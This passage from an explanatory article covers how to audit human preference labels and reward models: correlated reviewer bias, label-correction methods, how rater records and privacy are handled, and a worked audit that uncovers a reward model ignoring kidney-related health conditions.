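(0.8 × 0.9²) / (0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.2²) = 0.99

But if the label favours the longer reply and the reviewers also prefer longer replies, they may approve the label 90% of the time even when it is wrong. Their approval then carries no information, and the chance stays at 80% no matter how many of them approve.

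Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that methods which treat such approvals as independent can assign arbitrarily high confidence to a wrong label. Their system jointly estimates the chance that the label is right and the chance that the reviewers share a bias, then decides whether to accept the label, request another review, get a fresh label or refer the item for a final decision. Where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, joint estimation lowered the expected cost of errors and checks by about 5% compared with estimating the two chances separately. To use the system, developers need to know how strongly the bias affects each kind of review, and they may not.

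Predicted disagreement among raters differs from disagreement among copies of a model. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model that predicts a spread of ratings to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Of the 50 prompts ranked most divisive, 21 involved a dispute over whether to comply or refuse, and eight were ambiguous requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing such prompts from benchmarks that name a single winner, but an audit of minority judgments should keep them.

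### Choosing what people should check

Human ratings are expensive, so several methods aim to send people only the comparisons most worth rating. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that with a small rating budget, choosing comparisons adaptively recovers people's preferences better than choosing them at random.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a general AI model to label every comparison, then trains a reward model on those labels. It ranks the comparisons by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. It keeps the labels with strong agreement and sends many of those with weak agreement or disagreement to people for correction. It then trains a new reward model on the corrected labels and repeats the process. On two datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the method matched the quality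 of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human ratings.

However, the method reverses the labels that conflict most with the reward model's scores, without human review. Suppose the AI labeller accounts for the kidney condition and chooses the reply with the warning, but most of its other labels favour confident recommendations. The reward model may then score the ibuprofen reply much higher, and the method would reverse a correct label. The reported savings don't rule this out, because the researchers measured success against the datasets' existing human labels, which may contain the same mistake.

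Sending people the cases on which a model is unsure also worked poorly in Shi and colleagues' study. Panels of three people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, while Sonnet was right and the panels wrong on 15.5%. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have raised accuracy from 65% to 78%. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–model pairing, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. This was partly because confidence was a weak guide to correctness. Sonnet stated higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one only about 73% of the time.

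People were less useful as a check on the model when they saw its suggestions. On questions Sonnet had got wrong, the panels' accuracy was 21% when they were shown up to three of its candidate answers, compared with 37% when they weren't. The study didn't establish that the suggestions caused the whole drop, but an audit should still hide the model's answers from the people checking it.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* tests an AI judge that defers on cases it is unsure about, and reports that the judge still makes confident errors, including on pairs where style favours the wrong reply. Some of the human review budget should therefore go to a random sample of the comparisons the model seems sure of. If people check 300 of these and find no errors, the error rate across all such comparisons is probably below 1%, provided the people can recognise the errors.

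### What to record, and how to protect raters

Many audits are impossible if the developer keeps only the winning reply. These records make the difference:

| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| A code for each rater | Finding preferences that the same people hold consistently |
| Relevant expertise or group | Checking whether the model fails one group more than others |
| Every label, including repeats | Separating slips from settled views |
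| Reasons and stated confidence | Finding considerations to test, and weak preferences |
| Prompt, replies and anything else the rater saw | Telling missing information from ignored information |
| Items that filters removed or changed, and why | Checking whether cleaning deleted a judgment |

Codes that identify each rater can reveal a minority preference that vote totals would hide. The Community Alignment dataset includes these codes. Most of its raters strongly preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Without the codes, those raters' votes would have looked like noise. Omar and colleagues note that many existing datasets don't identify the raters.

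HelpSteer2's original release excluded comparisons with high disagreement and included only combined labels. Zhang and colleagues could study the disagreements because the dataset's creators helped them obtain and release the individual ratings.

These records also create privacy risks. A rater who writes "I'm on dialysis and this would hurt me" has disclosed a health condition, and a label such as "pharmacist, aged over 60" may identify one person in a small pool. The developer can store names separately from codes, ask only about characteristics the audit needs, let raters decline to answer, and avoid publishing results for very small groups. Managers should not use the records to punish dissent, since raters who fear dismissal will start guessing what the majority wants. Prompts are sometimes confidential too. Xu and colleagues point out that a customer's own experts may be the only people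 allowed to see all its data, in which case those experts have to do the checking.

Companies have published some of the tools and tests for such audits. Cohere, the AI company behind Alloula and colleagues' study, released the English prompts and its evaluation code but described the multilingual set as internal. OpenAI's HealthBench paper compared its AI grader with physicians on each theme. But these papers evaluate AI judges, and neither reports how often a commercial chatbot's reward model fails on particular kinds of exception.

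### An audit of 10,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons held out from training, each with one rating. As in the earlier example, 100 of them are exceptions. Raters are right 80% of the time on both ordinary cases and exceptions, while the reward model is right on 85% of ordinary cases and 10% of exceptions. In 40 of the exceptions, the user mentions a health condition that rules out the usual medicine. The other 60 have nothing in common. The developer doesn't know these accuracy rates, which comparisons are exceptions, or what any of the exceptions share.

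The developer samples 1,000 comparisons on which the rater and model disagree and 300 on which they agree. Fresh raters judge them without seeing the earlier verdicts, and write a sentence explaining each choice. For a disagreement, two votes out of three decide. To overturn an agreement, all three fresh raters must reject it. If errors are independent, the expected results are:

| | In the dataset | Sampled | Fresh raters overrule the model |
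|---|---|---|---|
| Rater and model disagree | 2,945 | 1,000 | 443 |
| Rater and model agree | 7,055 | 300 | 9 |

Stopping as soon as the outcome is certain keeps the total to about 2,700 fresh ratings, compared with the 30,000 needed to collect three for every comparison.

The developer then sorts the sampled disagreements into 50 groups, using the considerations that raters mentioned and a search of the prompts. In most groups, the fresh raters overruled the model about 44% of the time. In the group where a health condition affects the choice of medicine, they overruled it in nine of the ten cases. At the usual rate, raters would overrule the model in at least nine of ten cases only about 0.4% of the time. But with 50 groups of that size, there is roughly an 18% chance of seeing this in at least one group by luck, so the result justifies further investigation but is not yet a finding.

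A search of the full dataset finds the other 30 comparisons of this kind. A pharmacist judges them without seeing any earlier verdict and finds the model wrong on 26. The original rater had made the same mistake on seven of those, so a search limited to cases where the rater and the model disagreed would have missed them.

Next, the pharmacist writes 60 minimal pairs with different medicines and conditions. The model chooses correctly in 51 of the 60 prompts that omit the condition, but in only 6 of the 60 that mention it. Since the condition appears in the text, the model is failing to use information in its input. The developer commissions several hundred training comparisons about medicines and health conditions, keeps the 60 pairs out of training, and has a pharmacist check new comparisons of this kind in the meantime.

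After retraining, the model chooses correctly on 57 of the 60 prompts with the condition, and its accuracy on ordinary cases hasn't fallen. With three failures in 60, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%. The developer uses the new model but keeps the pharmacist's check, because a mistake could damage someone's kidneys.

Assuming an ordinary rating costs $1 and an expert verdict costs $10, the fresh ratings would cost $2,700 and the pharmacist's first 150 verdicts would cost $1,500. Writing the pairs and the new training data would cost extra.

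The audit helps much less with the 60 unrelated exceptions. About 15 of them appear in the sample of disagreements, and the fresh raters side with the original rater on 13. Those 13 are scattered among 443 upheld dissents, most of which involve ordinary model mistakes. The developer can correct each label but can't use the corrections to predict which exceptions the model will miss next.
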